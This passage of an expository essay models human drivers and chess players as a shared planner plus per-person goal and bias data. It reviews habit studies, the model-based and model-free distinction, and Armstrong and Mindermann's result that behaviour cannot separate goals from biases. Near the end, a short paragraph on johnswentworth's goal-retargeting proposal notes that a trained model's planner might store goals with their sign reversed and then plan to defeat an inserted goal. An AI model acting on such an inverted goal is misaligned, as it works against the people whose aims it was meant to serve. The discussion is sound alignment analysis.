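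The results in people are much less clear. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues. Volunteers pressed keys to earn two snacks for either one day or three, then ate one of the snacks until they were sick of it. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing. Three later studies failed to reproduce this difference. In two of them, most people in both groups kept pressing, which the researchers took as a sign that one day was enough to form a habit.

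Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps for later. They had 107 students earn pictures of gold bars and diamonds, worth the same amount of money, and then announced that one of the two would now reduce their earnings. About two thirds of the students clearly adjusted their key presses, and most of the others adjusted a little. Six times as much training did not make students less flexible, since 40 of 52 in the heavily trained group adjusted clearly, compared with 31 of 55 in the other group. Students who adjusted less also tended to like the two pictures more equally, so some had probably misunderstood the announcement.

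Habits do appear in other experiments. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) report in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* that people have trouble overruling habits when they must respond within about 600 milliseconds. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a mobile game and found that habits did grow with training. Results from a few days of practice in a quiet laboratory may therefore be a poor guide to how a driver behaves in heavy traffic after taking the same route for years.

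### Planned and cached choices

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes another experiment, designed to measure how much each person relies on planning. Seventeen people each played 201 rounds of a two-step game. In each round, the player first chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own second screen 70 percent of the time and to the other symbol's screen 30 percent of the time. The player then chose between two more symbols, which paid money with probabilities that slowly changed.

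Rounds are most informative when symbol A unexpectedly leads to B's usual screen and the player wins there. A player who simply repeats winning choices will choose A again, while one who plans will switch to B, because B is more likely to lead back to the winning screen.

Researchers call the planned choices *model-based* and the repeated ones *model-free*. In the simplest version, a model-free learner keeps a *cached value* for each action, a running estimate of the reward that follows it:

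new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

where α is the learning rate. Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two:

value = w × planned value + (1 − w) × cached value

If every estimate starts at 0.5, α is 0.4, and a win counts as 1, the surprising win raises the cached value of A to 0.7, which is 0.2 above B's. It also raises the estimate for B's usual screen to 0.7, so the planned value is 0.56 for A and 0.64 for B, a difference of 0.08 in B's favor. The player therefore repeats A unless w is above about 0.71. The median w in the experiment was 0.39, which gives cached values 61 percent of the weight. People also tended to repeat their previous first choice whether or not it had led to a win.

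Storing w for one person takes about 3.8 bits, by the rule that a fitted number takes half of log2 n bits. If Bob knows the earlier choices and winnings, he can recompute the cached values, so they need no storage.

It is doubtful that w measures habit, though. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, gave people more detailed instructions and found little or no sign of model-free choice. As they explain in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, the new instructions told a story about causes and effects instead of presenting abstract symbols and probabilities. Simulated players who planned well but misunderstood the game also produced the mixed pattern, and many real participants misunderstood it. For those participants, a predictor should store a false belief about the game instead of a weight on habit.

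The test can also fail in the other direction. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) showed that small changes to the design can make purely model-free players look like planners. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original game gave people no real incentive to plan. Nebe and colleagues add that the game's constantly changing rewards should discourage habits, and that earlier studies found at most a very weak link between model-free choice and persistence after devaluation.

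### Cached values or mere repetition

If habits are cached values, people repeat an action because it was rewarded in that situation before. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed in 2019 that repetition alone is enough to form a habit, whatever the reward. In a book chapter, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues note that this matches much older ideas of habit, including William James's. In a simple version of the repetition account, each action has a strength in each situation. Taking an action moves its strength a fraction α of the way toward 1 and moves the strengths of the alternatives the same fraction toward 0.

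Nebe and colleagues studied habits with two new tasks. One varied how often people chose an option separately from how much reward it gave, and the other gave no rewards at all. They found that choosing an option more often in training led to stronger habits later, and that these habits had little to do with the value-based measures. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) also found that habits strengthened through repetition alone. But Nebe and colleagues found no evidence that six laboratory measures of habit overlapped, or that any of them matched what people reported about their habits in daily life. A predictor therefore probably can't replace a record of someone's habits with one number for how habitual they are.

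Without a person's history, a predictor needs an entry for every habitual situation, whether habits come from repetition or from cached values. If they come from repetition, the only history Bob needs is the person's past actions, which he has already decoded. Cached values also depend on past outcomes, such as how long each trip took and how much the driver minded. Alice can send the travel times once for everybody, and the driver's goal data include how much she dislikes delay. A cached value is therefore still connected to the driver's goal, while a habit formed by repetition alone may not be.

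### Fragments of earlier plans

People can also store parts of a plan and reuse them. In *Interplay of approximate planning strategies*, Huys, Lally and colleagues (2015) found that people planning sequences of moves each came to favor particular sequences. In *How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time*, Daniel, Schuck and Niv (2015) explain that participants planned three to five moves at a time on a six-location map like the one in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*. Participants broke long plans into pieces that mostly ended with the most profitable move, and they reused earlier pieces instead of working them out again. Which pieces a person reused depended on their early experience with the task.

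People lost little by using the shortcuts. In one five-move problem, the best route earned 70 points but began with a large loss, and participants most often chose a route that earned 60.

Storing a remembered sequence of turns as a fragment takes fewer bits than storing each turn as a separate exception. In the town with 1,000 road segments and three turns at each, a fragment of ten turns takes about 26 bits, 10 for the starting segment and 16 for the turns. The same turns would take about 88 bits as ten unrelated exceptions. A planner can also use the fragments directly. Éltető and Dayan's *Habits of Mind* proposes a search that treats a practiced sequence as a single jump, which makes a deep planning problem shallow. The shared planner would then need a short personal list of jumps for each driver.

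### A record that grows with people and places

Habits are the most serious threat to the planner's advantage because, unlike impatience or a mistake that all drivers share, they can require a separate entry for every combination of driver and junction.

Suppose that each driver, out of habit, leaves the planned route in 50 of 200 situations. Listing these exceptions takes about 240 bits per driver, twelve times as many as describing the driver's goal. If a driver starts driving in a second town and forms habits there at the same rate, the list doubles, while the description of the goal may need only another address. For a million drivers in one town, the lists take 240 million bits, so the shared planner's 20,000 bits hardly affect the total.

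A habit adds to the bias data only when it leads to a different action than the planner would choose. A commuter who takes the fastest road out of habit acts just as a planner would until a faster road opens. The amount of bias data therefore depends on how many habits people have, how often their circumstances change, and how long they take to adjust.

### A commuter and a new road

Many habits began as sensible choices. Gershman and colleagues describe a common proposal that planning controls behavior early in learning and habit takes over later. If so, a predictor could often reproduce a habitual route by running the planner on the roads as they were when the habit formed.

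A commuter's usual road takes 25 minutes. A new road opens that takes 20, but she stays on the old one for 40 mornings. Roadworks then close the old road for two mornings, so she has to try the new one, and she keeps using it for the remaining 58 of the first 100 mornings. Bob knows the travel times and the closure. Each predictor below assigns 95 percent probability to the road it predicts, so a correct prediction takes 0.07 bits and a wrong one takes 4.3. The totals cover the 98 mornings when she had a choice and include everything stored about her except her goal.

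| Predictor | Stored besides her goal | Road predicted before the closure | Road predicted after it | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Nothing | New | New | 177 |
| Habit record | "Old road here" | Old | Old | 263 |
| Habit record with an end date | The same entry and a date | Old | New | 23 |
| Learning history, cached values | Learning rate and w | Old | New | 14 |
| Learning history, repetition only | Learning rate | Old | Old for 12 mornings, then new | 62 |

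The planner is wrong on 40 mornings, and the plain habit record is wrong on 58. Adding the date of the switch fixes the record, but Alice knows that date only because she has the whole log, so she could not have used it to predict the switch.

Cached values do predict the switch. Suppose drivers expect any road they haven't tried to take 30 minutes, and this driver relies mostly on her cached values. Her estimate for the new road stays at 30 minutes until she drives it. With a learning rate of one half, driving it on the two mornings of roadworks lowers her estimate to 25 minutes and then to 22.5, so she prefers the new road. Under the repetition rule with a learning rate of 0.05, the same two mornings reduce the old road's strength only from about 1 to 0.90, so the rule predicts that she will go back. Its prediction changes only after 14 trips on the new road.

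The example is a favorable case for cached values because the driver switches immediately. After the London Underground strike, at most about one in twenty affected commuters changed route as a result, though many of the others may have had no better route to find.

Bob also cannot always regenerate a habit. If the log begins after the habit formed, Alice must send the habit itself, or Bob must infer it from the first few mornings. A habit that began with a chance event, such as a diversion in a driver's first week at work, does not follow from her goal. The participants in Huys and colleagues' study all had the same goal but came to favor different sequences.

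People seem to rely heavily on the planner when they predict others. Gershman and colleagues showed 264 people a character who took the shortest path home either twice or eight times before a shortcut opened. After two trips, 94 percent of observers predicted the character would take the shortcut, and after eight trips, 86 percent did. Real people may be slower to change. In a virtual-maze study that Gershman and colleagues cite, most participants overlooked half of the available shortcuts after nine repetitions. In another of Gershman and colleagues' experiments, 51 people estimated how likely a commuter was to stick to his usual route after up to 100 days. Although the question mentioned habit, their average estimate leveled off at about one half.

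### Habits that many people share

Some habits are so common that a predictor can store them once. In the *Stroop task*, people see the name of one color printed in another, such as "red" in blue ink, and they are slow to name the ink color because reading the word is automatic. The predictor can use one entry to predict this delay for almost everyone who reads the language.

People share such habits because they have had the same practice. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which volunteers learned to call certain shapes by color names. At first, a shape's actual color interfered with naming the shape more than the shape's new name interfered with naming the color. After extensive practice, the name interfered more. A predictor might therefore store one description of a culture's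 usual practice, such as driving on the left, but this would not cover an individual driver's usual route past the church.

### People who simplify their own behavior

Habits may also take fewer bits to describe than a list of exceptions suggests, because people simplify their policies. *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (Lai and Gershman, 2024) measures a policy's complexity as the average number of bits an action carries about the situation. With three equally common situations, a different action for each gives a complexity of 1.58 bits. Using one action for two of them gives 0.92 bits, and always taking the same action gives zero.

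A person with a limit on this complexity does best by choosing action a in situation s with a probability proportional to

P(a) × exp(β × Q(s, a))

where Q is the expected reward, P(a) is how often the person takes that action overall, and β is larger for people who can use more information about the situation. A Boltzmann model leaves out P(a). Suppose a driver goes straight on 80 percent of the time and turns left 10 percent, and β is 1 per minute saved. At a junction where turning left would save one minute and those are the only options, a Boltzmann model predicts a left turn 73 percent of the time. The compressed policy gives 25 percent, and she turns more often than not only if turning saves at least 2.1 minutes.

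Lai and Gershman tested the idea on 200 people who learned which of three keys to press for each of three images. In one condition, the same key always earned a reward for all three images, and two of the images each had a second key that did so just as reliably. For those two images, people preferred the shared key by about 0.3 standard deviations, whereas a Boltzmann model predicts no preference. When the time limit dropped from two seconds to one, policy complexity fell by half a standard deviation, and people more often pressed the generally useful key for an image where another key was better.

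This kind of simplification also shortens descriptions that don't use the planner. If a driver goes straight in 160 of 200 situations, left in 20 and right in 20, her full table takes about 184 bits instead of 400. The allowance for bias data in the 1,000-driver example then falls from 360 bits to 144. About 24 unrelated exceptions would use that up.

But exceptions that result from simplification follow a pattern. Suppose the planner would turn in 80 situations, but the driver turns in only 40 of them and goes straight in the rest. Bob needs about 80 bits to specify which of the 80 turns she skips, while 40 unrelated exceptions would take 208 bits. A planner that included Lai and Gershman's formula could predict many of the skipped turns from β alone, because they should mostly be turns that save little time. It would not need to store P(a) either, since the rewards, β and the frequency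 of each situation determine it.

Moskovitz and colleagues apply description length to habit itself. They propose that people act so as to maximize

reward − λ × [L(default policy) + L(actual policy, given the default)]

where λ sets how much simplicity matters. The expression in brackets is a two-part code like Alice's. The default policy is a simple summary of what has usually worked, which plays the part of habit, and deliberate control overrides it at a price that grows with the size of the departure.

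They simulated this with two neural networks, one for the default and one for control. In a navigation task where one of two destinations came up more often, the default network learned to ignore the instruction about where to go. When the researchers removed the control network, the agent always headed for the more common destination. Some patients with frontal brain damage similarly go to familiar places instead of the one they were told to find. Longer training also made the simulated agent slower to abandon an action that no longer affected reward. These matches are qualitative, and in the two-step game the two networks separated cleanly into planned and model-free choice only with carefully chosen settings.

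In this scheme, people act from habit by default and plan only the exceptions. A predictor could work the same way, storing a compressed default for each person and a shared planner for when the person overrides it. The defaults would still differ between people who live in different places and have practiced different things. The planner would save bits only on the overrides, so it would be worth storing for people whose goals or surroundings change often, but much less so for a commuter who makes the same trip every day.

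## Why behavior does not separate biases from goals

A commuter who stays on the old road for 40 mornings after a faster one opens may be acting from habit, or she may like the old road because it runs along the river. The habit would belong in her bias data and the preference in her goal data, but both predict the same route. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that observing her in more situations cannot determine which explanation is correct.

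Milder versions of this ambiguity were already known. Doubling every reward leaves the best actions unchanged, which is harmless because the order of preferences is the same. Other ambiguities disappear once an observer sees perfect planners act in enough different environments. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe arises once we accept that people may plan badly, and no amount of observed behavior removes it.

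Behavior also provides far fewer numbers than an observer wants to infer. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives a formula for counting both. By this formula, in a town with 1,000 road segments and three turns at each, a driver's policy has 2,000 independent probabilities, while her rewards, patience and beliefs about where each turn leads involve about three million unknowns.

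### Any goal fits any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann write p for the planner, R for the reward function and p(R) for the policy that the planner returns. They assume the observer knows the environment and the person's entire policy π, including what she would do in situations that never arise. The observer only has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is to choose a planner that returns the policy whatever reward function it receives. If a driver goes straight to her office each morning, her behavior is therefore consistent with wanting to reach the office and planning well, or with wanting to reach the sea and planning very badly.

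This is a *no-free-lunch theorem*, a result that no method of inference works without assumptions about what it is likely to find. It matters most to someone who wants to help the driver. A policy's regret is the reward a person loses by following it instead of the best policy for her goal. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any policy a helper follows, there is a reward function under which that policy has at least half of the largest possible regret. The driver's behavior does not rule out that reward function.

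### Three pairs that explain nothing

Suppose that a driver passes three junctions on her way to work.

| Junction | Faster turn | Her turn |
|---|---|---|
| School | Left | Left |
| Bridge | Right | Right |
| Church | Right | Left |

Most people would say she wants to get to work quickly and turns left at the church out of habit. This explanation is the intended pair. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate pairs that produce the same turns.

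The indifferent pair combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that always returns "left, right, left". On this account, she wants nothing and would make the same turns whatever her goal was.

In the greedy pair, the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function copies her policy. She gets a reward of 1 for turning left at the school, right at the bridge and left at the church, and 0 for any other turn. Under this pair, she never makes a mistake, because she wants to make each turn she takes.

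The anti-greedy pair reverses both the reward and the planner. The turns she takes earn −1 and the others earn 0. The planner picks the action with the lowest reward, so under this pair she takes each turn because she hates it.

### Why simplicity does not remove them

A preference for short descriptions is not enough to rule out these pairs, even though they look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and prove that all three degenerate pairs are within a constant of the shortest pair that fits.

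The proof starts from that shortest pair, whatever it is. Suppose it takes 20,000 bits. One short instruction runs the pair's planner on its reward function to get the policy. A second turns the policy into a degenerate pair. For the greedy pair, the second instruction defines a reward of 1 for any action that matches the policy and 0 for any other, and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. If the two instructions take 100 bits together, the greedy pair takes at most 20,100 bits. The extra 100 bits don't increase with the complexity of the person.

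The size of the constant depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the intended pair is written as the single character "0" and every other pair is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit the result to languages that can express the simple instructions briefly, as ordinary ones can.

Counting computing time as well as program length still does not favor the intended pair. The greedy planner runs the copied policy once for every possible action, so with three possible turns it does three times the work. This adds only 1.6 bits in a measure that adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. A measure that adds the running time itself could penalize the greedy pair heavily, but Armstrong and Mindermann describe a planner that detects a copied policy in the reward function's code and runs it only once. The indifferent pair already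 runs the policy only once.

Limiting the length of the reward function alone still allows the indifferent pair, and limiting the length of the planner alone still allows the greedy pair. Even requiring both parts to be about equally long doesn't exclude such pairs, because a pair can be indifferent at some junctions and greedy at others.

Finally, any pair (p, R) has a twin, (−p, −R), where the planner −p reverses the sign of its reward and then does what p would do. The two reversals cancel, so the policy is the same. In the example, the twin driver wants to get to work as late as possible and is bad at it, except at the church, where her habit serves her goal. The twin is at most a few instructions longer than the original, and it may be shorter. For example, a route finder usually stores travel times as positive numbers and looks for the smallest total. We know these numbers are penalties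 only because programmers label them that way. If we read them as rewards, the program describes people who like delay and plan to avoid it.

### The part that is a conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any pair people would endorse as a fair account of someone's goals and biases is considerably longer than the shortest pair that fits their behavior, but the argument so far does not show this. They do not try to prove it, since a proof would need a formal definition of a fair account, and such a definition might already solve the problem.

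Their main argument uses *anchoring*, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates toward it. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers. A fair account has to specify how strong the effect is for each person and product, and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The same is true of every other bias, so the intended pair determines how much the person loses through error in every situation. This information is trivial for the degenerate pairs, because the indifferent and greedy drivers never lose anything and the anti-greedy driver loses the same amount at every step.

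*Toy model of preference bias and extra information* shows how anchoring can hide a preference. A woman bids for chocolate in an auction whose rules give her a reason to bid what it is worth to her. Before each sale, the announcer mentions the number 60 or 0. She bids €50 for milk chocolate after hearing 60 and €30 after hearing 0. For dark chocolate, she bids €40 and €20 after the same numbers. She may value milk at €40 and dark at €30, with anchoring moving each bid by €10. Or she may have no bias and enjoy naming a price near the number she has just heard. She may even prefer dark, if hearing milk called "sweet" raises her bid by €10 and hearing dark called "sour" lowers it by €10. Six such combinations produce identical bids, so identifying the right one takes log2 6, or about 2.6, bits of information beyond the bids.

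Further experiments would help only if we also made further assumptions. If the woman could choose the number, she might choose 0 if she enjoys matching it, because she could then happily bid low, or her own valuation if she knows she is prone to anchoring. But an observer could explain the second choice by another pleasure, naming numbers close to her true valuation. That explanation seems far-fetched because we already assume that people want money and regard the announcer's number as irrelevant.

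Armstrong and Mindermann's other arguments are less direct. Judgments of what is rational differ between cultures and between people within one culture. In a study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, people disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A division of behavior into goals and biases would therefore also contain information about whoever made it. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule that extracts goals from behavior without finding one.

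People do judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable planning, which they could not have learned from behavior alone. Economists make similar assumptions explicitly. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that a server wants to win the game. This let them infer from the direction of each serve what the player believed about his chances.

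### Could the intended pair be the shortest?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected that the conjecture does not follow from these arguments. Human behavior is complicated, so every program that generates it is long. The intended pair could therefore be very long and still be the shortest such program. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because the shortest way to write the copied policy would be to run the intended planner on the intended goal.

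Kokotajlo also thought the argument proved too much, because it would apply to physics as well. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions. A degenerate alternative has empty initial conditions and a single law that everything happens as it did. This alternative is also at most a constant longer than the shortest description, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

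Armstrong answered by comparing two files, each compressed as far as possible. The first unpacks into an image that stands for the person's policy. The second unpacks into the same image and another large, complicated one that stands for the facts about which of her acts are biases. The second file must be larger unless the second image follows from the first in some simple way. Kokotajlo replied that this assumes the point in dispute. If the intended planner and goal together are the shortest program for the policy, a compressed copy of the policy already contains them, and adding the facts about bias makes it barely longer. Armstrong agreed that this was possible, but said that nobody has found a simple way to get from behavior to biases, which he took as evidence against it.

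In the paper's published reviews (NIPS, 2018), a reviewer raised much the same problem, objecting that an earlier draft assumed without justification that the facts about bias are complicated even for someone who knows the policy. The reviewer also worried that the constant might be large, but later found the explanation of the assumption convincing.

Kokotajlo's objection shows that the conjecture has not been established. The short restatement in *Preferences and biases, the information argument* goes too far for the same reason, because it treats "people are fully rational and always do what they want" as strictly simpler than any explanation with biases. The fully rational explanation still has to specify what people want at every moment, and the shortest way to do that might be to use the intended planner and reward.

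The conjecture also matters more than the phrase "within a constant" suggests. A common way to apply Occam's razor is to halve a description's probability for each extra bit. If the intended pair were the shortest and the greedy pair were 100 bits longer, the intended pair would be 2^100 times as probable. The case against Occam's razor therefore depends on the degenerate pairs being shorter than the intended one, which the proof does not show. The sign-reversed twin is harder to dismiss, because its length differs from the intended pair's by only a few bits and either could be the shorter.

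Nobody in this exchange defended the idea that the shortest program for a human consists of a planner and a goal. Kokotajlo did not believe it, and expected the shortest program to have many components, where people could dispute which ones count as the person's goals. His expectation seems a better reason to accept the conjecture than the two files are. If the commuter's fondness for the old road and her habit of taking it come from the same component, nothing in the shortest program will mark that component as a fondness or a habit.

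Another commenter said that none of this prevents predicting behavior, because a prediction needs only the policy. Kokotajlo and the commenter agreed that separating biases from goals becomes useful for asking what would have happened in different circumstances. Armstrong similarly said that a physicist with unlimited data and computing power could finish predicting, but someone looking for a person's preferences would still have to decide what counts as a preference.

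### Many people with one planner

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof concerns one person. Predicting N people adds the constraint that one planner must turn each person's reward function into that person's policy. The following extension is not in their paper or in the discussion of it.

The indifferent planner returns the same policy for every reward, so it cannot predict both of two drivers who turn differently at the same junction. A planner could still predict every driver if it contained all their policies and used the rewards as labels. For example, a constant reward of 0.001 could mean "act like driver 1" and 0.002 could mean "act like driver 2". Any set of different rewards could serve as the labels, so the no-free-lunch theorem still holds. But this planner is equivalent to the separate tables, and we can exclude it by fixing the planner before we know which drivers it has to predict.

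The greedy planner doesn't need such a list, because it can use a copy of each driver's policy as her reward. In the made-up city of 1,000 drivers, storing these copies separately takes 400,000 bits, the same as the tables. A shared route planner and the drivers' goals take 40,000 bits if nobody departs from the plan. Simplicity therefore counts heavily against the greedy planner with separately stored rewards, although it did not when there was only one driver.

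But a program can also generate all the rewards together. It stores the 20,000-bit route planner and 1,000 addresses, works out every driver's turns, and gives each of those turns a reward of 1. The greedy planner then takes the rewarded turns. The program is 40,000 bits long, plus perhaps 100 bits for the instructions that assign the rewards, which stay the same length however many drivers there are. The route planning now happens in the code that produces the rewards. Data from many people can therefore show that a shared planning procedure produces their behavior, but not whether that procedure belongs to the planner or to the goals.

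The sign reversal is also possible with a shared planner, but it allows fewer combinations. If each of the 1,000 drivers had her own planner, an observer could reverse each driver's goal independently, giving 2^1,000 combinations. If they share one planner that treats all rewards alike, reversing it reverses every driver's goal at once, leaving only two. An observer who learned from another source that one driver wants to arrive early would then know the sign for all of them.

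In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) pointed out the sign problem for one person who performs many tasks with the same planner. This case has the same mathematical form as many people sharing a planner. The researchers then tried to learn the planner and the goals from behavior. Their simulated people moved around small mazes in which seven squares carried a positive or negative reward. Some planned perfectly, and others were shortsighted, impatient, or over- or underconfident about where a move would take them. Half of the twelve types also acted with random noise. A neural network designed to carry out planning steps learned one planner for each type and a map of rewards for each maze.

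The researchers then measured how often the network predicted a person's moves after the walls changed, and how much reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the goals the network had inferred. The table gives the range of prediction accuracy across the twelve types and the average reward.

| Training of the planner | Moves predicted (percent) | Reward earned (percent of maximum) |
|---|---|---|
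| Together with the goals, from a random start | 62–73 | 3 |
| Together with the goals, after practice at imitating perfect planners | 56–64 | 86 |
| On 7,000 mazes whose goals the network knew | 55–63 | 90 |

The random start gave the best predictions for nearly every type, but the goals it inferred were almost worthless. Each reward map probably held the information its planner needed, but in a form only that planner could use. Training a planner to imitate perfect planners built in the normative assumption that people are roughly good at getting what they want. This made the inferred goals meaningful but did not improve the predictions. The tests used simple programs in simple mazes, so the size of the effect may be quite different for people.

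### Only the total is fixed

Fixing the planner in advance does not separate goals from biases either. Rawat and Rust consider a *softmax* planner, which acts like a Boltzmann model but also accounts for its own future randomness. They show that it reproduces any policy exactly if the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. Suppose a driver turns left at the church 90 percent of the time. Her rewards are ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11 for left and ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30 for right. The planner chooses in proportion to the exponentials of these rewards, which are 0.9 and 0.1 again. Because the exponentials add up to 1 at every junction, the expected future reward is ln 1 = 0 everywhere, so looking ahead never changes the choice.

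This is a version of the greedy pair for people who act partly at random, and it leaves the bias data empty. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows more generally that any policy in which every action has a nonzero probability has an explanation of this kind, but the resulting reward need not be the person's own.

A fixed planner does determine the total length of a driver's per-person data. If Bob already has the shared planner, this data is the shortest message from which he can work out her policy. The choice of programming language changes its length by at most a constant, because Alice can switch languages by sending a translator once for the whole city.

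In the earlier example, Alice sends 291 bits to describe a driver's address and 60 exceptions, and the message is the same however we divide it between goals and biases. If the exceptions are habits, the 20 bits for the address are goal data and the other 271 are bias data. If they are tastes, such as liking the road past the church, all 291 bits describe the driver's goal. We could also say that she drives toward the office out of habit and wants nothing, which would make all 291 bits bias data.

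The comparisons between planners and tables therefore still hold, provided that they use total bits. The 360-bit allowance for bias data assumed that a goal takes 20 bits. Without that division, the limit is 380 bits for everything the predictor stores about an average driver. A particular bias still lengthens the message if the planner cannot reproduce it in a few bits, whether we call it a bias or a taste. So the impossibility results give no reason to think a predictor is more or less likely to use a shared planner.

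Two descriptions that agree about a person's past behavior can still predict different future behavior. For example, rewards that copy a commuter's old turns predict that she will ignore a new road, as the plain habit record did, but a stored address predicts that she will switch to it.

Some differences of this kind are hard to see in advance. Rawat and Rust describe a way to change rewards without changing behavior, by adding a bonus for entering a place and taking it back when the person leaves. If turning toward the bridge earns a driver 10 extra points and leaving the bridge costs her 10, her best route to work stays the same. Suppose a diversion then sends everyone who turns toward the bridge onto the ring road. She still gets the bonus for the turn but never loses it. If a minute is worth one point, someone using the altered rewards would predict that she will accept a delay of up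 to ten minutes to make that turn.

Data from before and after such a change can expose the altered rewards. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two sufficiently different environments identify a person's rewards up to a constant, if the observer already knows how the person plans. Training a predictor on many towns, road closures and strikes would therefore favor storing something that works like an address. It would not favor an address over the sign-reversed version, or over rewards generated by code with a planner inside, because all three can make the same predictions in every environment.

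This ambiguity matters for johnswentworth's proposal to replace the goal inside a trained model's search process. A network could predict everyone correctly while storing their goals in reverse, if its planner minimized the goals it was given. Writing the intended goal into that network without reversing it would produce plans to defeat the goal.

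## How much data one person requires

Maia-2 sorts chess ratings into 11 levels, so stating a player's level takes about 3.5 bits. Two players at the same level can still play quite differently if one likes to attack and the other prefers to trade pieces and wait. Recording such a difference is worthwhile only if it saves more bits across the player's games than it takes to store.

### Recognizing a player by style

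McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, tested whether ordinary chess players have a recognizable style. They trained a network on 63.7 million games by 16,181 players. The network turns a player's moves in one game into a vector of 512 numbers. Training moved the vectors of games by the same player closer together and those of games by different players further apart. A player's vector is the average over their games, so the network can represent a new player without retraining.

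The researchers then compared 100 games by a player who was not in the network's training data with 100 other games by each of 2,844 candidates, and looked for the closest match. With the opening moves removed, they found the right player 86 percent of the time. Including the openings raised this to 98 percent, but a simple comparison of opening moves alone reached 93 percent, so memorized openings explain much of that result. When the candidates were all 41,184 players in the data, the network identified the right one 54 percent of the time.

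Recognizing a player takes little information from each move. Identifying one of 2,844 people takes 11.5 bits. If a player makes about 20 moves per game after the opening, 100 games provide about 2,000 moves, and each needs to provide only about 0.006 bits about who is playing. A player can therefore be easy to recognize even if knowing who they are barely helps to predict any one move.

### A separate network for each player

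To measure the gain in prediction, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, took the Maia network for players rated 1900 and fine-tuned a separate copy for each of 400 players, training it further on that player's games. The table compares each player's own network with the original Maia network closest to their rating. It excludes the first ten moves of each game, five by each side.

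| Games by the player | Nearest Maia (percent) | Player's own network (percent) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7 | 49.7 | −3.0 |
| 5,000 | 53.2 | 55.0 | +1.8 |
| 10,000 | 52.8 | 55.6 | +2.8 |
| 20,000 | 52.4 | 56.4 | +4.0 |
| 40,000 | 52.8 | 58.0 | +5.2 |

Fine-tuning on 1,000 games made predictions worse, probably because the network fitted chance patterns in the small sample. With more games, fine-tuning improved predictions even well beyond the opening, in positions that almost never appeared in the training data, so the networks had learned more than memorized sequences of moves.

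The networks also learned personal mistakes. Given 100 games by one of the 400 players, the researchers could identify the player 98.3 percent of the time by checking whose network predicted the moves best. When they used only blunders, the figure rose slightly, to 98.9 percent. The particular blunders players make seem to be at least as individual as their good moves, even if many players may blunder in the same positions. Learning these stable, personal errors uses the data set aside for a person's biases.

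A whole network is a very wasteful way to store one player's habits. The layout of each Maia network implies about one million parameters, which take 16 million bits at 16 bits each. (Monroe and colleagues give a total of 92 million parameters for all nine networks, about ten times what this layout implies.) The prediction errors that McIlroy-Young and colleagues report imply that a player's own network saves at most about 0.3 bits per move outside the opening, or about 400,000 bits over 40,000 games of 35 moves. Most of the player's network repeats what the shared network already contains, so Alice could send only the changes, but she would have to compress them to about a fortieth of the full network's size before sending them was worthwhile.

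### A short vector for each player

Playing 5,000 games takes about 1,000 hours, and fewer than one percent of Lichess players have done it. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Maia4All, a method that needs about 20 games to imitate a player. Training started from Maia-2 and used 1,100 "prototype" players, 100 at each rating level, with up to about 2,500 games each. Each prototype had a vector of 128 numbers, and training adjusted these vectors together with the shared weights. This allowed the shared weights to capture how players differ.

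For a new player, the researchers froze the shared weights and fitted only a new vector. They used a second network to compare the player's moves with those of the prototypes, then started the new vector at a weighted average of the most similar prototypes' vectors.

The next table shows results for 110 new players, with prediction errors converted to bits. The last two columns are rough estimates. One is the saving per move multiplied by the number of moves used to fit the vector, about 40 per game. The other uses the rule that each fitted number takes ½ log2 n bits.

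| Games used | Moves matched (percent) | Saved per move (bits) | Saved over as many moves (bits) | Size of the vector (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, rating only | 51.5 | – | – | – |
| 20 | 53.2 | 0.076 | 61 | 617 |
| 50 | 53.3 | 0.087 | 174 | 702 |
| 200 | 53.5 | 0.095 | 759 | 830 |
| 500 | 53.7 | 0.100 | 1,990 | 914 |

By this estimate, Alice should send a vector only for players with more than about 200 games, although 20 games are enough to improve predictions. The vector is probably shorter than estimated, because the prototypes already determine much of it.

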